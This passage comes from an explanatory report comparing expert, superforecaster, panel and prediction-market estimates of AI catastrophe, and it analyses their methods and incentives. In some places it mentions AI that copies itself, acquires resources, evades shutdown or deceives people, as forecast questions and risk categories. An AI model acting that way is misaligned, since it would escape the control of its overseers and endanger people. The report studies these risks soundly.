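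Hadshar found that the people with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' answers, were less worried than the rest. This may not show that lower forecasts are more accurate. Among the top fifth, the median chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, but that fifth contained just five AI experts. Superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting one another, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which would give an expert at 3% a better score than an expert at 40%, whichever of them is right about AI.

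### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and the organisers expected each of them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved people for this concerned group. Because the organisers chose both groups for their disagreement, the gap between them doesn't show how far experts and superforecasters differ in general.

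The project addressed most of the complaints about the tournament. Participants forecast one main question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was strictly defined as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read essays making the case for AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view.

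The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. The arguments contributed little to even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public were reacting to AI just after GPT-4's release. About as many sceptics lowered their forecasts as raised them, and the group's mean fell slightly.

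In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side had, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. Adversarial collaborations also usually convert few people. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted.

### Which near-term events would change their minds

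The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change someone's estimate for 2100. They turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of existential catastrophe if it did. The table gives the group medians for six of these questions. For comparison, the starting estimates were about 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group.

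| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
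| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.10% | 2% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% | 40% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answer would change a forecast on average, weighting each possible change by its probability. On that measure, each side's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Sceptics would be influenced by superforecasters but not by alignment researchers, while the concerned group would be influenced by both, though much more by alignment researchers. A theoretical solution to alignment would nearly remove the concerned group's worry but would not change the sceptics' views, presumably because they had never given theoretical arguments much weight.

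The question about copying and shutdown would narrow the gap between the two sides the most, but only by about 5%. The expected difference between a typical pair of opponents would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Several topics prominent in public debate, including faster US economic growth and compulsory testing of AI systems, had no value for the median person on either side.

This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because a forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% can't expect more than a one-in-ten chance of reaching 1% without contradicting themselves. People with very low estimates must therefore consider almost any single question unlikely to change their minds much.

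These conditional forecasts are also fragile, because they come from at most 11 people a side and participants made most of them in ten minutes. In the ten-minute round, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe rose to 37% on the condition that two AI incidents killed large and growing numbers of people. When participants spent about an hour on a very similar question, the median instead fell below its starting point, to 17%. Either change is defensible, since such incidents would show that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting.

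### What was left of the disagreement

Despite their different headline figures, both sides thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

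Most of the gap between the groups disappeared when the question covered a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy. This question also included milder harms, so the longer period isn't the only reason the forecasts were closer. The sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. When the organisers asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1%, several times their figure for existential catastrophe. But the concerned group's median was 32%, so most of the disagreement wasn't about how hard it would be to kill everyone.

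The disagreement rested on different views of how the world changes. The sceptics reasoned from the fact that it usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the fact that less intelligent animals, such as the large mammals of most continents, often died out after humans arrived. Each side therefore treated its own expectation as the default and thought the other had to justify departing from it. Sceptics stressed how many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group stressed that survival would also depend on many things going right.

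Whether forecasters list the steps that extinction requires or the safeguards that survival requires can matter more than any individual estimate. If extinction requires five independent steps and each has a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires five independent safeguards to work and each has an 80% chance, the probability that at least one fails is 67%. People could agree about many of the facts and still reach estimates this far apart because they disagree about which list is right.

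In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, readers argued about the burden of proof. One thought the concerned side had to rely on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with all of history, whereas a sceptic could point to the historical record. Another replied that this was no excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and if an argument doesn't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not strong enough. The reply is a fair reason for caution about high estimates, but it is weaker support for a figure as low as 0.12%, since a forecaster who distrusts long arguments should also hesitate to be nearly certain about the next 80 years.

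### Why experts and superforecasters differ

Self-selection probably explains some of the gap, since the tournament's experts included generalist researchers on existential risk as well as well-published AI scientists. It may also have affected the 2026 survey of safety leaders. The tournament's experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear weapons and pandemics, though the difference was much larger for AI. In their 2025 article, Karger and colleagues also report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and that they overestimated how worried other people were. This would be natural for people who mostly talk to colleagues who agree with them. The article's explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them.

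However, self-selection can't explain the whole gap between experts and superforecasters. Most respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey don't work on AI safety, yet their median was 5%. The survey question was broader, but that median is closer to the tournament experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The superforecasters' habits seem at least as important. They earned their reputation on short-range questions, where starting from how often something has happened before usually works well. In the tournament, they only matched the experts' overall accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Past frequency gives no clear starting point for estimating the risk of extinction by AI. Humanity has survived every technology so far, which suggests a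 tiny probability, but none of those technologies was more intelligent than its makers.

Unequal knowledge is the explanation with the least support. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. But people who aren't worried have little reason to read about safety, so their lack of concern could be why they know less about it. In the 2023 Expert Survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on the arguments without becoming much more worried.

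Eight weeks may be too short to gain a technical understanding of AI, and some sceptics acknowledged that they lacked one. Several of the concerned participants, however, had strong public records in short-range forecasting and still gave high estimates. The organisers had picked these participants because they were worried, so their estimates don't indicate what good forecasters usually think, but they do show that forecasting skill alone does not lead people to a low number.

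## Standing panels and Delphi studies

The tournament and the adversarial collaboration each ended after a few months, so their figures show what people thought in 2022 and 2023. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members get a new survey about once a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

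### Who sits on the panel

In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute looked for people policymakers were likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists and research staff at think tanks. Twenty of the experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom had already taken part in demanding studies for the institute.

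Each wave has five or six questions with written resolution criteria, and members explain their answers. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year. The institute adds accuracy prizes based on proper scoring rules, but it cannot award them for forecasts of what will happen by 2100. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. That is more time than most respondents can have spent on the Expert Survey, but far less than the tournament's participants spent on their forecasts.

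Non-response is a problem here too. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists completed a survey. But the institute knew enough about the people it invited to compare them with those who replied. In the first wave, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, compared with 14% of invitees. The institute counted anyone who works on AI safety or existential risk as having such ties. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

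The institute weights answers so that the sample roughly matches the invitees on age, experience, effective altruist ties and several other traits. Murphy and colleagues found that this hardly changed their results, but those results came from the first three waves, which dealt with AI progress, science and adoption. A surplus of people who work on AI safety would probably distort a question about catastrophe more than one about electricity use. The superforecasters are a simpler case, since 60 of the 67 invited took part.

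### Changed minds and changed samples

When two surveys with different respondents give different results, the cause may be a change in opinion or the change in respondents. Suppose half of 100 respondents put a risk at 2% and half at 10%, for a mean of 6%. If 20 people from the lower half skip the next survey, the mean rises to 7% although nobody has changed their mind. A similar change in respondents may partly explain why the Expert Survey's median rose from 5% to 10%.

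A panel's organisers can take the people who answered both of two rounds and compare each person's answers. This matters for LEAP because the number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. Sarma and colleagues also see repeated questioning of one panel as a possible way to tell real changes of opinion from noise. However, the comparison leaves out everyone who quit, and members can read the panel's published results, so their views may converge without their having learned anything new about AI.

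The institute repeated a question for the first time in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question, first asked in the summer of 2025, was how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Members spread their probability over the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

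A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap between them roughly halved in nine months. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

Although the average changed little, many individuals changed their forecasts substantially. About 15% (roughly 40 people) raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% (roughly 29) lowered it by as much, a difference that chance alone could produce. The levels that members considered most likely give clearer evidence of a shift. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" as the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, and among superforecasters that outcome replaced "technology of the decade" as the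 most common choice. Because these are the same people, new recruits can't explain the change.

A higher level on this scale doesn't mean more expected harm, since a technology can transform society for better or worse. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Of the next two waves, Wave 9 dealt mainly with risks, while in Wave 10 the panel forecast large gains from rapid progress, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

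### Catastrophe forecasts from Wave 9

The panel answered Wave 9 between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before the AI results and incidents of late 2026. The institute asked panelists to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the experts' medians with those from the 2022 tournament, which used the same death threshold but specified no scenario for AI progress.

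| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow (2026) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid (2026) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament AI experts (2022) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

Assuming rapid progress raises the experts' estimates fivefold for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelvefold for 2030. The 2030 ratio deserves little weight because it involves a figure as small as 0.08%.

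The slow scenario assumes that AI is still only an assistant in 2030, but it assumes nothing about progress after that. An expert who expects a breakthrough in 2035 should include its dangers in the slow-progress forecast for 2050. Some of the 1% and 2% in that row may therefore be risk from later rapid progress.

An overall probability would need a weight for each scenario. The panel's first wave included a question on which scenario would best match reality, but titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, disputes that the answers can be used as probabilities. The institute's Wave 9 summary also has no catastrophe figure for the moderate scenario. If the risk in that scenario falls between the other two, the overall estimate for 2050 would be between 1% and 5%.

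That would be no higher than the 5% from the tournament's experts in 2022. But the tournament's small group of AI experts included specialists in existential risk, while LEAP includes dozens of economists and a wide range of policy researchers, so the comparison doesn't show that four years of AI progress have reassured the experts. The institute can avoid comparing different groups by asking the LEAP panel the same question again, but its catastrophe figures so far come from a single wave.

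The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the experts' median was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Medians can't be divided and subtracted exactly, but these figures imply that the experts put the risk from everything else, such as nuclear war and pandemics, at around 5% in both cases. They seem to think that rapid progress would increase the risk from AI without much reducing other risks.

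In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the death toll could reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected that smaller disasters would first frighten governments into taking protective measures.

The panel's experts and superforecasters think a smaller disaster is likely. The superforecasters' median probability that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it will come by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. For the experts, this implies a roughly 31% chance of such an event by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces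 into critical infrastructure.

One Wave 9 question had a 2040 deadline, but it was about authoritarian government rather than deaths. Of the ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classes only China and Russia as authoritarian. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least four of the top ten will be in that class by 2040, whether or not AI is the cause. Without that assumption, the median expert expected the number to stay at about two.

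### Whether the old gap persists

In the tournament, the gap between AI experts and superforecasters seemed to come partly from the experts expecting powerful AI sooner. That difference in timing no longer appears on LEAP. In Wave 8, both groups gave a median chance of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks. Assuming the panellists do agree, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The superforecasters also gave the higher estimate for the smaller AI-driven event.

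None of this shows that the two groups now agree about catastrophe. The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives catastrophe medians only for experts, and the adversarial collaboration showed that agreement about the technology is poor evidence of agreement about mass death. The superforecasters on LEAP may well expect AGI in the 2040s and still think a catastrophe is far less likely than the experts do.

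### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to find out which of AI's dangers are the most serious. In this method, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers show everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, and each expert can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful participant to sway the others. Repeating the questions also lets people who misread a definition correct themselves, so less of the remaining disagreement is due to confusion.

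The MIT team held its rounds in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, participants saw charts of the earlier ratings, along with their colleagues' comments. Their own previous answers were already filled in, so keeping them took no effort. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. After the third round, they still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

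All the participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years or had made at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Only 163 came from the 826 people whose invitations the team could track. The rest joined through a public form or professional networks, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer may be more worried than other experts. Participants also selected which risks to rate, based on what they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

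The 24 risks ranged from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals that conflict with human ones. For each risk, participants distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming business as usual, with no further measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective measures. Under business as usual, participants gave 18 of the risks a mean chance of catastrophic harm above 10%. The table shows four of the most severe.

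| Risk | Business as usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the cause is misuse, an accident or the AI's own goals. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both this category and the next, so the percentages can't be added together. The team didn't ask for the chance that at least one of the 24 risks becomes catastrophic.

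The answer format may have raised the figures. A participant with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the points evenly over the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe. Even with practical measures in place, all 24 risks got at least 5% on catastrophe, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups. The participants probably didn't have a specific path to global disaster in mind for each of these.

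Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, citing dam safety guidelines. But they describe their percentages as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The results are therefore more useful for ranking the risks than for judging whether any exceeds a fixed safety limit.

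### Comparing the MIT figures with the panel's

The MIT study's highest figure for 2030 is 21.5%, while LEAP's median for the same year is 1% even if progress is rapid. These estimates are compatible because the two define "catastrophe" differently. LEAP requires over 800 million deaths, while the MIT study requires only a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or an equally grave intangible harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Every LEAP catastrophe would also count in the MIT study, so the MIT event must be at least as likely and could be far more likely.

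The MIT team also reports means, whereas LEAP reports medians. Very high answers raise a mean more than a median, and participants still disagreed after the third round, so such answers probably raised the MIT figures somewhat.

LEAP's smaller event allows a stricter comparison. Apart from intangible harms, anything that meets the MIT threshold should also meet LEAP's lower threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion. The LEAP experts' medians imply a chance of about 16% of such an event by 2031. The MIT experts gave 21.5% by 2030 to one of 24 risks, with a much higher death threshold. If the two groups held the same beliefs and understood the questions the same way, the MIT figure should be lower, unless intangible harms account for much of it.

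The use of means and the choice of experts could explain some of this. Another likely reason is that LEAP asked about a single event, while the MIT participants judged the harm from each risk over five years and could add up many small losses. Some evidently thought in yearly totals. One estimated that biased AI decisions in areas such as hiring, insurance and lending cost more than $2 billion a year. Another asked whether to judge harm in absolute terms or relative to a world without AI.

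Losses counted this way can reach $100 billion quickly. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and five years at that rate would total more than $100 billion. LEAP's median expert expects the yearly figure to rise to $46 billion by 2031 even if AI progress is slow. Only part of that crime will involve AI, but a participant who expected AI to be behind most of it could have given a high chance of catastrophic harm without expecting anyone to die. Neither team asked its experts separately about the chance of a million deaths, so it is unclear how much of the 21.5% reflects a fear of mass death.

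## Prediction platforms and markets

In the surveys, tournaments and panels, organisers chose the respondents and closed each question after a few weeks or months. Prediction platforms let almost anyone answer while a question is open, which can be for decades. Their figures can follow events day by day, but only if people keep updating their forecasts.

### How Metaculus makes its figure

Metaculus asks users for probabilities and publishes a "Community Prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. According to its FAQ, the site keeps each user's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest (n = 1) to newest, and weights each in proportion to e^√n. The Community Prediction is the value with half of the total weight on either side.

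If five people forecast 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 3%, in that order, their weights are 2.7, 4.1, 5.7, 7.4 and 9.4. The last two forecasts have more than half of the total weight, so the Community Prediction is 5%, although the ordinary median is 20%. The effect is weaker in larger groups but still strong. With 145 forecasters, the newest 15 have about half the weight.

The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, as a Metaculus employee notes in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*. On a question that nobody visits, the newest forecast can be years old and still count the most. Metaculus limits this by withdrawing forecasts that users haven't renewed within 10% of the question's lifetime, though users can change that setting. The limit is about two years for a question that runs from 2018 to 2040 and about eight years for one that runs from 2018 to 2100.

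Until November 2024, Metaculus also calculated a figure that gave more weight to users with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, this figure was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108.

A critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* points out that users can't choose how much to bet, so someone bluffing counts as much as an expert. But the median also keeps one very confident person with an absurd number from moving the result very far.

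### How a market sets its price

In a prediction market, a Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and a No share pays $1 if it doesn't, so people read the price of a Yes share as the event's probability. On a real-money exchange such as Kalshi, traders deal with each other. If one offers 12 cents for a Yes share and another offers 88 cents for a No share, the exchange can collect the combined dollar, give each trader their share and show a probability of 12%. A Yes buyer who believes the probability is 20% expects to gain 8 cents per share.

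On Manifold, where people bet a play currency called mana, they trade mostly with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. In the simplest version, the program holds y Yes shares and n No shares, keeps y × n constant, and quotes n / (y + n). Say it holds 300 Yes and 33.3 No shares, so that the product is 10,000 and the price is 10%. A trader now spends 10 mana on Yes:

1. The program turns the 10 mana into 10 Yes and 10 No shares and adds them to its pool, which then has 310 and 43.3.
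2. To bring the product back to 10,000, it gives the trader 79.2 Yes shares and keeps 230.8.
3. The new price is 43.3 / (43.3 + 230.8), or 15.8%.

On Manifold, a bet of 10 mana has raised the probability shown by more than half. New users receive 1,000 mana, so the price in a small market may reflect little more than the opinion of the last person to bet. The same bet would have moved the price less in a market with a larger pool.

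### Questions that name 2040

The best-known figure for 2040 comes from a Metaculus question about whether the platform itself will predict that AI "continues to pose a global catastrophic risk" by 2040 (Metaculus, 2018). In early 2025, the Community Prediction from 145 forecasters was 85%, with the middle half of answers between 65% and 90%. This is a forecast of what Metaculus will predict, not of harm. The question closes on 1 January 2040, and Metaculus plans to resolve it that July.

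The question depends on a future forecast rather than a death toll, so a user could without contradiction give it 85% and give a catastrophe before 2040 0.1%. A Manifold market on whether a serious AI incident will cause a severe public backlash by 2040 is similarly easy to misread. It stood at 66% in January 2025, but its outcome depends on how the public reacts as well as on what the AI does.

Other Manifold markets do cover deaths. A user called Scrooge McDuck created a series of them, each with a death toll ten times the previous one, including *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* These were the prices in April 2025.

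| Deaths from one AI disaster before 2040 | Price | As a share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | |
| 1,000 | 60% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 81% |
| 1 million | 25% | 86% |
| 10 million | 18% | 72% |
| 100 million | 16% | 89% |
| 1 billion | 7% | 44% |

*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* says that deaths from AI probably follow something like a power law, as deaths from plagues and wars do. Each tenfold increase in the toll would then cut the probability by roughly the same factor. On a smooth curve from 78% to 7%, each probability would be about 71% of the one before it, but in the actual prices this figure ranges from 44% to 89%. Traders may have had reasons for the uneven drops, but the market for 10 million deaths had only nine traders and a volume of 262 mana, so a few small bets could have caused them.

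The bottom row comes closest to a catastrophe, since a billion people is about an eighth of humanity. Its 7% is higher than the 5% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for 2050, although their estimate covers ten more years and assumes rapid progress. If that market was as thinly traded as the one for 10 million deaths, the comparison means very little.

A different market, Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths before 2040?*, stood at 10% in April 2025 with three traders, compared with 25% for the same death toll on McDuck's ladder. Its terms are narrower in most respects. They exclude deaths from human decisions in which AI is only a tool, and incidents where the operators knew of the risk and ignored it. The second exclusion might cover many disasters, because years of public warnings about AI could count as knowledge of the risk.

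Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* splits the same event by date. Its prices were 3% for the period before 2030, 7% for 2030–2035 and 5% for 2035–2040, a total of 15% by 2040. The two markets should agree, and a trader could have profited from the difference, but there was little trading. The page showed identical prices and the same volume of 338 mana in June 2025 and February 2026. The prices were also 11% for 2050–2075 and 31% for 2075–2100, a pattern that is hard to explain as anyone's considered view.

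In Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), 66 forecasters estimated when the last human would die. Their median was March 2046, with quartiles of November 2032 and January 2101. Linear interpolation between the lower quartile and the median would put nearly 40% of the risk before 2040, but the question does not measure how large the risk is.

### Metaculus' chain of questions

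Metaculus users have also estimated extinction risk through a series of conditional questions. A user called Tamay started this Ragnarök series in 2018, and each question after the first assumes that the previous event has happened. The first question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), covers any cause and any five-year period. The second, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), is whether such a catastrophe would be due to a failure of AI. The third, from 2019, is whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%.

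| Link | Community Prediction | Middle half of answers | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 35% | 10–60% | 398 | August 2025 |
| AI is the cause, if there is a catastrophe | 28% | 13–54% | 410 | November 2025 |
| At least 95% of people die, if AI is the cause | 22% | not shown | not shown | August 2025 |

Multiplying the first two gives 9.8% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and multiplying all three gives about 2.2% for near-extinction. The 9.8% is almost the same as the 10% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave, assuming rapid progress. But the experts' median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%, which leaves roughly 5% for causes other than AI. The Metaculus figures leave about 25%, so the agreement about AI may be a coincidence.

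Errors in a chain multiply as well. If each of three links is too high by a factor of 1.5, the product is too high by a factor of 3.4. If each link is off by a factor of 1.5 in a random direction, some errors cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about two.

The forecast for the last link has changed a lot. It was 57% with 230 forecasters, 45% with 241 forecasters in March 2025, and 22% that August. The copy showing 57% has no reliable date, but the smaller number of forecasters suggests that it is the oldest. With the other two links held at their 2025 values, these forecasts would give a near-extinction risk of 5.6%, 4.4% and 2.2%, a fall of more than half with no change in the estimated likelihood of an AI catastrophe.

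Thin participation helps explain this. Eleven newcomers to a crowd of 230 would hold nearly a third of the weight. In March 2025 the middle half of the answers ranged from 13% to 86%. Many users thought an AI catastrophe would probably kill nearly everyone, and many others thought it very probably wouldn't. With few answers in between, a small shift in weight from one group to the other can move the median a long way. A second analysis by a Metaculus employee, *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus*, calls the recency-weighted median "a bit jumpy" and finds that a single person can change the median's score by 5–10% even on questions with more than 100 forecasters.

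The estimate for the second link also changed. In October 2024, 368 forecasters gave it a median of 35% and a mean of 40.2%. A year later, the median had fallen to 28%.

Even if every link were stable, the product of three medians wouldn't be the typical user's estimate of the whole chain, because multiplying them ignores how users' answers to different questions are related. Suppose half the users put AI's share of the risk at 50% and its chance of killing nearly everyone at 80%, while the other half say 10% to both. Given a catastrophe, the first group's answers imply a 40% chance of near-extinction by AI and the second group's imply 1%, for an average of 20.5%. Multiplying the average answers instead gives 30% × 45% = 13.5%.

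Different people also answer different questions in the chain, and their answers can be inconsistent. At one point, the shares for nuclear war, AI, natural pandemics, climate change, nanotechnology and "other risks" added up to 105%, even without engineered pandemics. Only 30 forecasters had answered the "other risks" question when its estimate was 20.6%. The chain also works best if at most one catastrophe occurs. If a nuclear war killed a tenth of humanity in 2040 and an AI did the same in 2070, it is unclear which the second question should count.

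### Incentives on catastrophe questions

Metaculus, like the tournament organisers, has the problem that nobody collects a score after extinction. The same problem affects smaller disasters to a lesser degree. Take a forecaster who believes that an event has probability q, and let s be the chance that the platform would still be scoring people after it. With the Brier score, stating p leads to an expected penalty of

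(1 − q)p² + qs(1 − p)²,

which is smallest when p = qs / (1 − q + qs). If the platform is sure to survive, s is 1 and honesty is the best policy. For extinction s is 0, and so is the best answer. Someone who believes in a 10% chance of a disaster that the platform has an even chance of surviving should state 5.3%.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which then stood at 5% with seven traders. He argued that in most such cases AI would kill everyone, so the market covers only the unusual case in which about half a billion people die and Manifold still pays out.

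Forecasters have very little incentive to shade their answers on a question that closes in 2100. If there is a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists by then, a 1% chance that the user is alive and a 15% chance that the user still cares, the probability that the score will matter to that user is about one in 10,000. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh that incentive. This argument is much weaker for 2040, because most users can expect to be around to see their scores, so they have more reason to shade their estimates down for 2040 than for 2100.

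Markets also have the problem that a bet on a distant event locks up money. Suppose that at the end of 2026 everyone agrees on a 10% chance of some event before 2040, and everyone can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar paid in 13 years is worth 53 cents today, so a Yes share is worth 5.3 cents and a No share 47.7 cents. Nobody wants to buy Yes above 5.3 cents, and nobody wants to buy No until the price of Yes rises above 52.3 cents. The price could stay anywhere between those two for years, because buying either share would be expected to earn less than 5% a year.

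For extinction, the lower end of that band is zero because a Yes holder can never collect. For these reasons, McDuck thinks prices on such markets behave more like opinion polls. Scoring gives forecasters an incentive to answer too low, while locked-up money allows prices that are too high to persist, so no simple correction would work for both platforms.

Shallow attention is harder to measure. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that under relative Brier scoring, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question should copy the crowd's average rather than skip the question. One of its authors, then among Metaculus' top 50 forecasters, thought that copying the median everywhere could put a new user in the top 100 within months. Metaculus has since replaced its points system with scores that compare forecasters with their peers. But the crowd's median forecast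 tends to beat the average forecaster's, so copying it should still help a forecaster's score a little. Each copied forecast raises the forecaster count without adding information, and makes the median slower to move.

According to *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, Metaculus users could for a long time enter only whole percentages from 1% to 99%. Someone who believed a risk was 0.1% had to enter 1%, ten times their actual estimate.

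Most proposed fixes replace extinction with something people would live to see. On McDuck's ladder, traders can collect on the lower rungs, and the slope of the prices gives some indication of the chance of something far worse. A commenter on a Manifold market about a billion deaths suggested asking about a sudden disaster that kills 100 or more people. Both ideas assume that small disasters are informative about large ones, and Yudkowsky objects partly because they may not be. Reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used, keeps the extinction question and pays people for predicting each other's answers. An exchange could also pay interest on locked stakes. At 5% a year, that would remove the whole band in the example above, but traders who correctly bet on extinction still wouldn't be alive to collect.

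### Open crowds and selected teams

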